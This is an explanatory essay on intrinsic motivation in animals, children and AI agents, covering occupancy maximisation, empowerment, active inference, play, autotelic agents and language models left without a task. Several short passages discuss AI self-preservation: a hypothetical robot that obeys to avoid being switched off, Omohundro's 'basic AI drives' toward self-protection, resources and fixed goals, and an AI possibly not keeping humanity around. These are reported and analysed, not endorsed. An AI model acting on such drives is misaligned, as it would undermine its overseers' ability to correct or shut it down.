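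Under the optimal policy, the agent still chooses randomly at a fork, taking each path with a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of γ times the path's value. When γ is 0.9, it takes the corridor about 147 times as often as it stays in the small room. The agent avoids death only because it could not act afterward. A fatal pit would therefore have a value of 0, and the agent would choose it over the small room about once in 513 times.

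Food becomes valuable in the same way. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated an agent in four connected rooms, with food in a corner of each. The agent lost one unit of energy per step and could no longer move once it ran out. With plenty of energy, it roamed through all four rooms, but when it was low and close to food, it went straight to the food. It also ate much more often if it could store only a little energy.

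### The ant comparison

Moreno-Bote and colleagues illustrate their view with two simulated four-legged "ants". One received a reward for its speed to the right and settled into running right. The other received only the occupancy reward and learned to walk, turn, spin and jump. This contrast is weak evidence for their view, because the first ant's reward favoured running right.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had made a fairer comparison, with an ant that received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. They made some of its actions random so that it varied its behaviour and survived about as long as the ant with the occupancy reward. The survival ant still barely moved for long periods, while the occupancy ant travelled much further and at many different speeds.

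In another test, the ants had limited energy and started some distance from food. The occupancy ant went directly to the food and then made excursions in all directions. The researchers trained five survival ants and excluded one because it often failed. The other four also reached the food in most runs, so going to the food is not evidence for occupancy in particular. The two kinds of ant differed in what they did when they had enough energy.

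### Whether the other theories are variations of the formula

Moreno-Bote and colleagues present empowerment, information gain and the free energy principle as variations of their formula. They acknowledge that some derivations are approximate, but the approximations remove important differences.

Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence what it later senses. As Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Empowerment* (2013), it is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its later sensations:

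empowerment = the maximum, over ways of choosing actions, of I(actions; later sensations)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that the actions carry about the sensations. Moreno-Bote and colleagues approximate empowerment by making α negative, so that the agent prefers predictable results. Consider three rooms whose workings the agent already knows. In one, four buttons produce four different results. In another, four buttons do nothing. In the last, a single button produces one of four results at random. The values of one step, in bits, are:

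| Measure | Four working buttons | Four dead buttons | One random button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy, α = 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Occupancy, α = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Occupancy, α = −1 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Empowerment | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The formula gives the dead buttons some value whatever α is, because it counts different actions even when they have the same result. Empowerment, by contrast, counts only differences that the agent can sense.

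Empowerment also measures what an agent could do rather than what it does. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the maximising choice of actions as a way to score a state, not a model of behaviour. An empowered agent can therefore go to a place with many options and stay there without using them, whereas an occupancy agent has to keep using its options to earn reward.

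Supporters of empowerment propose it as the motive at the top of the hierarchy. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) suggests that being in control of the environment is the common theme of the drives that help an agent survive.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues approximate information gain by treating the agent's beliefs as its state and making α large. This works for the robot looking for a cup in four drawers. Opening the first drawer gains 0.81 bits of information on average, which is also the entropy over the robot's possible next beliefs. The approximation is poor when evidence is unreliable. If the cup is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, and a sensor names the right room 60% of the time, the robot's next belief is equally likely to favour either room. The entropy over its possible next beliefs is therefore 1 bit, but the reading provides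 only about 0.03 bits of information.

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, starts from the need of living things to stay within a narrow range of states. An observation is surprising to the extent that the agent's model of the world makes it improbable, and free energy is an upper limit on this surprise. In active inference, the principle's account of action, an agent chooses the actions with the lowest expected free energy:

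expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the gap between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers. The preferred outcomes work much like set points. Ambiguity is how imprecisely the agent's observations would reveal the state of the world. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) splits the sum of risk and ambiguity differently, into learning about hidden states, learning about the model's parameters, and reaching preferred outcomes. The sum therefore includes something like curiosity as well as something like appetite.

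Moreno-Bote and colleagues derive the principle from their formula by making α large and adding a reward of α log q, where q is the probability that the agent's preferences assign to the next state. The algebra is right for risk but leaves out ambiguity. The added reward is also extrinsic by their own definition, and it opposes the rest of the formula. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel conclude in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* that an agent following the principle settles into a low-entropy distribution of states, whereas an occupancy agent tries to spread out.

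Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, makes a better case that these theories are related. Kiefer treats maximum occupancy, empowerment and active inference as ways of maximising entropy under different constraints, but thinks that a negative α departs from the spirit of maximum occupancy. Kiefer also argues that a full version of active inference does reward variety in the agent's policies. The main remaining difference is that the constraint that keeps the agent alive is explicit in active inference but implicit in maximum occupancy.

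Reductions also run in the other direction. Kiefer cites earlier work that treats empowerment as the special case of active inference in which all policies are equally risky. According to *Active Inference* (2026), an agent that minimises free energy gains empowerment as it explores, so a designer need not add empowerment as a separate aim. If each theory can include its rivals as special cases, a shared formula is not a reason to treat occupancy as the most basic motive.

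The theories also lead to different behaviour. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compared them on a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners. Food came and went at random, and an agent had to stand on a source to tell whether it had any. The occupancy agent roamed until its energy fell below about half of its maximum, then headed for food. The active inference agent also became less variable as its energy fell, but it usually stayed near one source. When the researchers adjusted it to match the occupancy agent more closely in lifespan and variety of actions, it travelled between the sources 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the occupancy agent.

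The empowerment agent also stayed near one source, but it looked only five steps ahead and the other source was eight steps away. Its behaviour may therefore reflect its short horizon more than its objective.

### Dark rooms and endless roulette

Each theory seems to imply absurd behaviour in some case. An agent that seeks information gain may watch a noisy screen forever if it doesn't know that there is nothing to learn. An agent that minimises surprise should shut itself in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens.

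Defenders of the free energy principle reply that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* points out that evolution can build in expectations, such as having enough sugar and water, and that most agents would find confinement in a dark room very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a human does not expect to spend long in the dark, though a bat might.

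This reply removes the contradiction but explains little by itself. If people leave dark rooms because they expect to be elsewhere, and bats stay because they expect to be there, then their expectations alone explain the behaviour. Moreno-Bote and colleagues also describe a harder version of the problem, in which the room contains food, water and everything else the body needs, so the person would never leave because of hunger.

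*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) offers another reply, that agents are unlikely to enter dark rooms because these provide no precise information and are therefore ambiguous. This explains why agents would avoid dark rooms but not why they would avoid dull ones, since a well-lit, familiar room with plenty of food would have little risk and little ambiguity. Consistent with this, the active inference agent on the grid stayed near a place where it could both eat and see clearly whether there was food.

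*The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* criticises another reply, that agents leave the dark room because they are optimistic about finding information and other benefits outside. In that sense, an agent would also have to be optimistic to seek out the dark room.

Maximum occupancy has the opposite problem. A gambler driven by this motive could play roulette forever if the table offered enough possible bets, because every spin would bring a huge choice of actions. The agents in the four-room world had at most nine actions, which gives about 3.2 bits per step, while choosing freely among 1,000 bets gives about 10 bits.

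An experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gives part of an answer. They made one of the four rooms noisy, so any action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring square. With α above 0, this randomness attracted the agent, but agents that gave more weight to the future spent less time in the room because they couldn't reliably reach food from there. A hungry gambler would likewise leave the table, but could come back after dinner. Setting α to 0 would remove the appeal of the wheel's random results, but not the appeal of the bets.

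A defender could count all the bets as one action, "placing a bet", but the theory's predictions would then depend on how someone divides behaviour into actions. Even in the simulations, the agent's behaviour changed when Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave it nine actions in every living state, including beside walls. When they instead measured variety relative to the number of actions available, the agent moved at random and soon died. The theory depends on an absolute count of actions, which is easy to make on a grid but not for the movements of a human hand.

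Moreno-Bote and colleagues regard these cases as caricatures that may never occur in practice, but think they could help researchers design experiments to tell the theories apart.

### Whether the theory explains particular appetites

The theory helps explain appetites in general. On the grid with two food sources, the agent's attraction to food grew as its energy ran down, faded after a meal and later returned. Keramati and Gutkin obtained such a pattern by specifying a set point, but this agent had no set point and no reward for food. Its designers did specify that energy falls by one unit per step, that food restores it, and that an agent without energy can only stay still. Under those conditions, any agent that values its future choices has a reason to eat.

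Kiefer objects to how the theory treats death. In the simulations a dead agent's future has no variety, but a real body decays and mixes with its surroundings, which is a state of high entropy, so death should attract an agent that simply maximises entropy. A defender can set α to 0, since a corpse performs no actions. But this assumes a prior division between the agent and its environment, which is the hidden constraint Kiefer says the theory needs.

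Particular appetites are harder to explain. The boy who ate salt from the shaker needed it to stay alive. A planner that maximised its future options would have sought salt only if its model predicted that going without would kill it, and a one-year-old has no such model. His craving must have come from a more specific mechanism. Moreno-Bote and colleagues allow for this and suggest that thirst, pain and fatigue may have evolved to warn an animal that it is close to death or injury. But natural selection for survival and reproduction would produce the same warnings, whether or not the animal's objective was variety. The researchers also mention survival as another possible objective.

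The theory is therefore consistent with an appetite for salt but does not predict it. Better evidence would come from animals whose needs are met, because survival and occupancy lead to different behaviour in those animals. The rodents that left free food to explore a maze fit the theory, but they also fit White's view that exploration is one of several motives and operates when hunger and other emergencies are absent.

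The theory's predictions also depend on what its user includes in the state. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated an agent that could open or close a fence confining its pet. The fence was open about half the time with α at 0 and almost always with α at 1, and they describe the agent's behavior in the second case as a basic form of altruism. The agent left the fence open because they had included the pet's location in the state, so the pet's random wandering added to the agent's own reward.

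If the household robot followed this principle, it would also behave selectively. It would drive to its dock, because it could do nothing with an empty battery. It might use the coffee grinder, because the handle gives it more things to do. But it would have no particular reason to bring its owner the cup, unless refusing would reduce its options later, for example because the owner would switch it off.

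## The view that play is the setting of one's own goals

In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) suggest that inventing problems, such as how to cross the dining room without touching the floor, is perhaps the most characteristic feature of children's play. On their account, players accept costs that seem unnecessary for the sake of rewards that seem arbitrary. A child playing this game rules out most of the ways across the room, whereas an agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle keeps many actions open.

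Suppose the household robot has a full battery and no errands, and already knows the hall well. It sets itself the task of carrying a cup down the hall while rolling only over the dark tiles. The task meets no need and teaches the robot nothing about the hall, so neither appetite nor curiosity explains it. To be playing, though, the robot also has to take its made-up goal seriously. If it rolled over a light tile whenever that was quicker, an observer would have no reason to think it was playing a game.

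### Costs that children choose

Chu and Schulz accept that children often play to find things out, and have contributed evidence for this themselves. They cite experiments in which eleven-month-olds banged toys that had seemed to pass through a solid wall, and dropped toys that had seemed to defy gravity. The infants stopped exploring this way once they saw an explanation, such as an archway in the wall.

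They object that such experiments leave out most of what children do. Children aged four to eight will shake a box of marbles for longer when it is harder to work out what is inside. Left alone with the box, they might instead roll the marbles across a table, or put the box on top of them to make a car. Children make plans and follow them, so this behaviour is not merely random.

In their first experiment, Chu and Schulz showed 24 children, aged three to six, three stories about pairs of characters doing the same task. In one story, one character picked up sticks from the ground while the other jumped for sticks in a tree. In another, one character pressed a single lift button and the other pressed fifteen. When the children were asked who was playing, 14 chose the inefficient character in all three stories, and nine did so in two. Chu and Schulz acknowledge that the children may have just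 picked whichever character looked more interesting.

The second experiment tested what children do themselves. Chu and Schulz had 38 four- and five-year-olds retrieve pencils and stickers, sometimes to help the experimenter and sometimes as part of a game. Some ways of doing this were needlessly hard, such as going for pencils on the wall that were just out of reach. The children were efficient when helping but went to unnecessary effort when playing. In further experiments, children showed the same difference when they had to search for something.

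The experimenter had used the word "play", which may have prompted the children to do something unusual. *Explore, Exploit, Create* partly addresses this concern with a study of free play. It reports that 140 adults and 19 children invented a wide variety of goals, and planned and took effortful actions to reach them without any external reward.

Another explanation is that players are practising. A crow that balances on an unstable branch may be improving its balance. Chu and Schulz think practice explains some play that takes extra effort but not all of it, because children also make things difficult when they already have the skills involved. Their examples are crawling around under a bed sheet and blowing peas off a plate.

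*In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) proposes a different benefit. Even a foolish or unachievable goal contains information that helps a person think, because they can judge ideas and plans against it. To keep to the dark tiles, for instance, the robot would have to work out how tightly it can turn, and it could use the answer for other goals after dropping this one. *The Red Spots Are Now Lava, We Shouldn't Step on Them*, an article on pretend play, quotes an earlier paper by Chu and Schulz on the same point, that ideas from play can be valuable apart from the problems that inspired them. The experiments show that children accept extra effort, but not that doing so makes them better thinkers.

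### Staying with an arbitrary goal

People also value a goal once they have chosen it. Chu (2023), in *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism*, found that both adults and children stuck with their goals when easier alternatives were available. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, describe a similar result from a game in which people had to reach either of two equally distant targets as fast as possible. Partway there, a disruption moved them closer to the target they had not chosen. Switching would have been faster, but they typically kept going towards their original target.

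A player's commitment to a goal can look like stubbornness. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, argue that stubbornness has three uses: it saves mental effort, protects a decision from interference, and keeps people motivated when no reward is in sight. All three apply to ordinary goals as much as to games. Players may therefore commit to their goals as people commit to any other goal, and play may differ only in where the goal came from.

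### Agents that choose their own goals

Engineers have built agents that choose goals for themselves. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) call them "autotelic", from the Greek words for "self" and "end". Unlike an agent rewarded for surprise, an autotelic agent has to represent goals.

In their scheme, a goal has two parts. The first is a compact description, z, and the second is a function that measures how far the agent has achieved what z describes. If the goal is to put something in a certain place, the reward might be

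R(s | z) = 1 if D(φ(s), z) < ε, and 0 otherwise

Here s is the state of the world, φ picks out the part of it that matters, D measures distance, and ε is the margin of error. Suppose φ gives the cup's position, z is the centre of the table, and ε is 5 centimetres. The robot gets a reward of 1 if the cup ends up 3 centimetres from the centre and 0 if it ends up 40 centimetres away. If z were a spot on the shelf, the same formula would reward the robot for putting the cup there instead. The policy also receives z, so a single network can learn to pursue many goals.

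The description can also be a sentence, such as an instruction to sort objects by size, with a reward of 1 when the instruction is carried out. Or it can be a set of weights. The household robot's designer gave fixed weights to cups, charge and prediction error, but an autotelic robot could choose a new set of weights each morning as its goal for the day.

The agent learns by repeating a loop:

1. It observes the situation and picks a goal, for example the one on which it expects to make the most progress.
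2. It acts, using the policy with that goal's description as an input, and stores what happened.
3. It goes back over stored attempts and relabels some of them with other goals. If the robot aimed for the table but left the cup on a chair, it can treat the attempt as a success at putting the cup on a chair.
4. It scores each attempt with the reward function for the goal now attached to it.
5. It uses the scores to improve its policy. It may also revise how it describes goals, how it scores them and how it picks the next one.

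Relabelling greatly reduces the amount of experience the agent needs, because a failure at one goal is often a success at another.

In step 4, the reward for a given goal depends only on the outcome, like the reward for delivering a cup to the owner. The intrinsic part is step 1, where the agent picks a goal using its own record of success and failure.

Colas and colleagues count an agent as autotelic if it selects its own goals, even when engineers have supplied the list of goals and the means of scoring them. One of their examples is Agent57, a learning system that sets the balance between intrinsic and extrinsic reward at the start of each training episode. Its designers did not describe this as choosing a goal. Colas and colleagues say that Agent57 is autotelic if the mechanism that sets the balance is counted as part of the agent, so whether a system is autotelic can depend on what someone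 includes in the agent.

These agents also differ from children at play. An agent that picks its own goals by expected progress does so to become more competent, and it drops a goal once it has mastered it. Chu and Schulz's examples include children who make an activity harder when they have nothing obvious left to learn from it, and many adults play solitaire for years.

### Games written as programs

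Most autotelic agents have simple goals, such as a position to reach or a short sentence to make true. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, wanted to capture goals as varied as the ones people invent. They built a simulated child's bedroom containing balls, blocks and other objects, and asked people online to explore it and invent a single-player game with a scoring system. Participants could then try out their game and revise it. After removing duplicates, unclear descriptions and games that broke the rules, the researchers had 98 games.

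Davidson and colleagues translated each game by hand into a small programming language. Every program specifies what the player has to do and how to score it, and some also specify how to set up the room or when the game ends. In one game, the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. A reward based only on the block's current position could not score this game, because the score also depends on where the player threw it from. They therefore wrote an interpreter that tracks the player's actions, records which conditions the player has met, and computes the score. This provides the kind of memory that fixed the two-state example for Markov rewards.

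The programs showed how people build games out of familiar parts. Participants threw balls and stacked blocks. A few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls. The programs contained 126 kinds of structure. The five most common made up nearly half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once.

Davidson and colleagues then built a system to generate new games. It first had to learn what makes a game look like one a person made. The researchers made many damaged games by replacing random parts of the real ones, and described every game by 89 features, such as its length, whether it contained redundant conditions and whether its parts were related. The system learned a weight for each feature so that real games scored higher than damaged ones.

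It then searched for new games with high scores. It kept an archive with one slot for each broad type of game, and repeatedly took a game from the archive and changed it at random. The new version went into the slot for its type if that slot was empty or held a game with a lower score. This stopped the search from producing endless versions of one good game. Half of the 2,000 results the researchers examined scored higher than the median human game.

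A separate group of 100 people rated a selection of games on five-point scales without knowing where they came from. "Matched" games were generated games of the same broad type as one of the human games, and "unmatched" games belonged to types that no participant had invented. The table gives the estimated differences in average rating:

| Rating | Human games minus matched games | Human games minus unmatched games |
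|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| Fun to play | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| Easy to understand | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| Creative | 0.23 | 0.49 |

None of the differences between human and matched games was statistically significant, but the uncertainty was large enough that human games could be about 0.7 points more human-like. The unmatched games did worse on everything in the table except creativity, where the difference was not significant. Their parts often made sense separately but did not belong together. One game combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks for no apparent reason.

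Games that the system scored higher also tended to seem more fun but less creative. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the system favoured the most typical games. They also doubt that their method could easily handle an abstract goal such as doing well in school.

The study is better evidence about the form of playful goals than about the motive for having them. Participants received $10 for taking part and a $2 bonus if their game met the requirements, so they had a reason other than fun to invent one. The generator produced thousands of goals but pursued none of them, so it did only the inventing part of play. Davidson and colleagues suggest that future agents could adopt goals of this kind, and that curiosity, empowerment or learning progress could help guide which goals a system generates.

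### How people choose between goals

Molinaro and Collins treat choosing a goal as a decision like any other, in which a person compares the values of the options. They describe several sources of these values. People return to tasks they have succeeded at before. People also predict where a goal will lead, and may decide to become a doctor because of the salary. And they copy others, and may want to be a doctor because people around them do.

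Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices in an online game in which 175 people played alchemists. On each of 144 trials, a participant chose a potion to attempt and then picked a sequence of ingredients. The game showed whether the potion had worked, but gave no other reward for success.

The researchers gave each potion g a total value, Q(g), which was a weighted sum of factors such as past success and recent improvement. The probability of choosing it was

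P(g) = exp(Q(g)) / (sum of exp(Q) over all the potions)

A potion whose total value is 1 higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

Recent improvement can't guide someone who has not yet succeeded. A person trying to open a combination lock fails every time until the last attempt, but each failure rules out a combination. Molinaro and colleagues represented this hidden progress by the share of possible recipes that a participant had not yet tried:

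share left = 1 − (recipes tried / recipes possible)

A potion with four ingredients had 24 possible recipes. After six different failures, 18 recipes remained, a share of 0.75, although the participant's success rate was still zero. The share of recipes remaining explained people's choices better than visible improvement did, though people differed in how they chose. An autotelic robot could also use this measure, for instance when searching for the order in which to press the buttons on an unfamiliar appliance. Participants chose from a list of potions, however, so the study does not show how people come up with goals.

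On this view, people first choose a goal, and the goal then creates the reward. Molinaro and Collins point out that a runner's satisfaction with a marathon depends on the time they had hoped for. People can also learn from a new outcome that means nothing in itself if it fits their current goal.

Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, put the reward first. They regard goals as summaries of what a lower-level reward system already favours, and show that a reward function can be rewritten in the form

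reward = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e₁(c) + e₂(a)

where c is the situation and a is the action. For a robot reaching for a cup, h(c) is the position of the cup and f(a) is where the robot's hand ends up, so the reward rises as the hand gets closer. The other two terms depend only on the situation or only on the action. Rolf and Asada prove that any reward function has a version of this form. In one of their experiments, a reward based only on how much things stood out visually led an agent to treat objects as goals and to detect its own hand.

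The reward hypothesis turns goals into rewards, and the proof does the reverse. The proof can't show that an agent has goals, because if every reward function can be written with a goal in it, writing one that way is no evidence about what goes on inside the agent. Rolf and Asada themselves say that general improvement, such as getting more reward, is not a goal in the narrow sense, because it specifies no value to reach.

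The two views are compatible if they apply at different levels. In an autotelic agent, a fixed preference for progress selects the goals, and each goal then determines what counts as success. It is harder to say what fills the role of that fixed preference in a child. If it is a preference for information or skill, play is an indirect way of learning. Chu and Schulz give examples that count against this, but they do not identify an alternative preference. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that their account is somewhat circular, like Juechems and Summerfield's, but they think the circularity might help explain habits and addiction.

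### Language models without a task

A language model can describe a goal in a sentence and start working on it, so it does not need the special machinery of earlier autotelic agents. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested what six models would do without an assigned task. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. At the end of a cycle, the program restarted the model with its full history and a note the model had written to itself. The model could store and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly.

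Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the model set itself a project and worked on it. In four, it ran experiments on its own behaviour. In the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
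| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one run, o3 chose to study ant colonies. Ants mark good routes with a chemical, and the model proposed adding a second chemical to mark bad ones. It turned this into an algorithm, analysed a small case mathematically and wrote a simulation. It could not run the code, so in the last cycle it worked through the program by reasoning and found four bugs. In another run, Gemini predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its stored notes instead, then redesigned the experiment to predict broader categories of action. Claude Opus 4.1 began one run with the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same after every plank has been replaced, and applied it to its own identity.

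The o3 run looks most like play as Chu and Schulz describe it, because nobody asked for an ant algorithm and the model kept to its project for most of the run. But the prompt did give the models instructions. The sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want" is itself an instruction, and the rest of the prompt was more specific. It described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it had to choose what to explore. It also explained the cycles, the memory and the operator, which made the model's own situation an obvious subject. And because the program restarted the model after every response, the model could not end the run by stopping.

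Chu and Schulz also told children to play, so an instruction does not by itself rule out play. But children play without being told to, whereas a language model produces text only when given input. A better test would vary the prompt and look for preferences that stay the same. Szeider used one prompt throughout, and it may have suggested the kinds of activity the models chose. The differences between models are therefore better evidence of stable tendencies than the kinds of activity are.

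Even those differences rest on three runs per model. Szeider also used settings that made the models' word choice nearly or completely non-random, which would tend to make a model repeat itself, though Grok 4 still did something different each time. The operator's replies influenced some runs too. When Claude Opus 4.1 asked about their conversation as a game, the operator answered that it could not be an infinite one, "since I'm mortal", and the model then wrote about how limits create meaning.

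No model asked for more abilities or tried to keep itself running after the session. This is only mildly reassuring, because the models had few tools to try with and only ten cycles. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and model design rather than to self-awareness. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, let a small model, Qwen3-4B, read and write files and run code. At the start of each run, the model proposed a task, then carried it out and saved a summary for later runs. The system prompt encouraged it to be curious about its surroundings.

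The model was good at completing its tasks but poor at choosing them. Over several unsupervised runs it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues note that these are common exercises in training data. The model explored its files only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then often got stuck rereading the same ones.

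Some of the repetition came from poor record-keeping rather than a lack of ideas. The model sometimes failed to save that it had finished a task, so it proposed the same task again in the next run. It chose the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to record each task along with its actions and their outcome. It also responded sensibly when a user asked for more novel tasks, but it did not save the request, so the effect soon wore off.

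Nachkov and colleagues based their observations on informal runs of one small model, which are weak evidence of what larger models would choose. They point out that the model had probably never been trained to come up with tasks, and they plan to train agents to do so. This training would require a reward for choosing tasks well. If the reward were for novelty or progress, the agent would set goals for much the same reasons as earlier autotelic agents, and it would have no reason to keep playing a game it had mastered.

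## Whether curiosity is an end or a means

A household robot may turn the handle of a coffee grinder simply to find out what happens. Or it may turn the handle because it expects its owner to ask for coffee one day and wants to be ready. The action is the same, but discovery is an end in the first case and a means in the second.

Curiosity can be an end for an agent and a means for whatever shaped it. Singh and colleagues selected reward functions for their simulated birds by counting the worms the birds found, so a taste for variety was selected as a means to finding worms. But a bird received its reward for variety whether or not it found a worm. The dispute here is about the agent's own motive.

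### Getting the benefits without the motive

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues that a mind can get the benefits of curiosity without valuing discovery for its own sake. An AI that achieves difficult things will probably have to notice when something surprises it and investigate until it has an explanation it can use. People do this out of curiosity, but an AI might do it because it has worked out that the explanation will be useful.

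Soares thinks people confuse three things: behaving as a curious person does, having a drive like human curiosity, and valuing discovery for its own sake. An AI may need the behavior without having the drive or the value. This matters to people who hope that a capable AI will share at least one human value, or will keep humanity around because humans are interesting. Soares suspects that the first hope is mistaken, and adds that even a curious AI could find more efficient ways to satisfy its curiosity than keeping people around.

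The argument relies on the value of information, which is the amount by which information raises the reward an agent can expect from its choices. Suppose an agent has N turns and two options. The known option gives a reward of 0.5 per turn. The unknown option gives either 1 on every turn or 0 on every turn, with equal probability, and one try reveals which. If the agent always takes the known option, it receives a total reward of 0.5N.

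If it tries the unknown option first, it earns 0.5 on average on that turn. Half the time it finds the better option and earns 1 on each of the remaining N − 1 turns. Otherwise it goes back to the known option and earns 0.5 on each. Its expected total is therefore

0.5 + ½ × 1 × (N − 1) + ½ × 0.5 × (N − 1) = 0.5 + 0.75(N − 1)

Subtracting 0.5N leaves a gain of 0.25(N − 1).

| Turns left | Known option only | Unknown option first | Gain from trying it |
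|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 21 | 10.5 | 15.5 | 5 |

A pure reward maximiser tries the unknown option whenever it has more than one turn left. On the last turn it gains nothing by trying it, because it has no later choice in which to use what it learns.

Such an agent will accept an initial loss to find out. If the unknown option has only a 20% chance of being the good one, trying it lowers expected reward by 0.3 on the first turn and raises it by 0.1 on each later turn. Exploring therefore increases total expected reward if the agent has more than four turns. The agent's calculation gives no weight to novelty or knowledge as such, though an observer might call the agent curious.

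The example is easy because the agent knows what it might learn, how likely each answer is and how it would use each one. The robot knows none of this about the coffee grinder. A planner that has to guess all three may explore less well than an agent that just likes unfamiliar things. Soares's argument shows that curiosity is unnecessary in principle, but not that a limited agent can do without it.

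### Whether training would produce curiosity anyway

One reply to Soares, similar to the argument in "Reward is enough", is that agents will learn curiosity wherever it raises reward and nowhere else. Curiosity raises reward only if the world contains something the agent doesn't yet know but could learn. The agent must also be able to remember what it learns, act on it, and live long enough to make up for the reward it lost while learning.

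Many animals meet these conditions, but machines may not. A kitten has to practise pouncing because no adult cat can copy its skill into the kitten's brain, but an engineer can copy a trained network into a new robot in seconds. A fleet of robots could also pool its experience, and might explore best if each robot acted on a different theory of how the world works until that theory succeeded or failed. The fleet would learn a great deal, although no single robot would seem curious.

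This reply supports Soares more than it opposes him, because it predicts when training will produce curious behaviour but not whether the agent will value its discoveries or only use them.

Another reply is that a superintelligent planner might calculate the value of information well, but a system has to become that capable first. Rewards for discovery are an effective way to train it, because they provide feedback when success is rare. On this view, powerful AI systems will be curious unless their designers work to prevent it. The Atari experiments of Burda and colleagues support the claim about training, at least for games with sparse rewards. Language models are a counterexample to any general rule, since they acquired much of their ability by predicting text people had already written, and so benefited from human exploration without doing their own.

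### Drives that serve other goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI with goals would try to protect itself, acquire resources and keep its goals from being changed, unless its designers counteracted these tendencies. He called them "basic AI drives". Here "drive" means a tendency that helps with almost any goal, not the strength of an appetite.

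Self-preservation is such a tendency. A robot that has to deliver a cup will keep away from the edge of the stairs because it can't deliver the cup if it breaks. It doesn't need a fear of falling or a set point for safety. The tendency lasts as long as surviving helps the robot deliver the cup. Unlike hunger, which builds up before a meal and fades after it, the tendency doesn't build up while the robot is in danger and fade after a period of safety.

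Suppose the owner buys a better robot and can run only one. If the old robot's only goal is that cups arrive, it has no reason to resist being switched off. A robot with an appetite for charge would head for its dock when its battery ran low, regardless of which robot was delivering the cups.

Searching for information can be a means to another goal, as self-protection can. A robot looking for a cup opens cupboards because one may be inside, and it stops when it finds one. Such motives can still be strong or harmful. A robot with an unending supply of errands would always have a reason to protect itself, and usually a reason to learn more.

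### Paying for information that cannot help

An experimenter can test whether an agent values information for its own sake by waiting until it has made its final choice, when nothing it learns can improve its decisions. The experimenter then offers to reveal what reward the other option would have given, in exchange for 0.01 of the agent's own reward. A pure reward maximiser refuses, but an agent that values finding out may accept.

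Looking must require the agent to give something up, because otherwise a maximiser would be indifferent to useless information and might look at it by chance. The agent must also have no later use for the answer. If it expects to play again with the same options, looking may help it choose better next time.

Habit is harder to rule out, because an agent that has usually gained reward from information may keep seeking it after the reward stops. Repeating the offer would help, since a habit should weaken if the information never leads to reward. Barto says that secondary rewards similarly lose their effect unless they continue to be paired with primary ones. A refusal is also ambiguous, because even a curious agent may refuse if it has to give up too much for the information.

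Monkeys come close to passing the test. In 2009 Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let monkeys choose between two targets before receiving a drink of water. One target led to symbols that showed whether the drink would be large or small, and the other led to uninformative symbols. The monkeys strongly preferred the informative target, even though their choice did not affect how much water they received.

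That information was free. In 2015 Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Bromberg-Martin offered monkeys gambles that differed in how much water they could win and in whether they would learn the result early. The monkeys reliably gave up some water to learn the result early, even though they could not change it.

This is good evidence that monkeys value information beyond the reward it helps them obtain. It is less clear that they value knowledge itself, because a monkey that dislikes suspense or enjoys looking forward to a large drink would also want early information.

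### When people explore after finding the best reward

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, tested whether people are drawn to randomness, as some curious machines are. Participants saw an image with three disks beneath it, and clicking a disk took them to another image. They had to reach a goal image five times. They knew there were three goal images, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not how the 61 images were connected.

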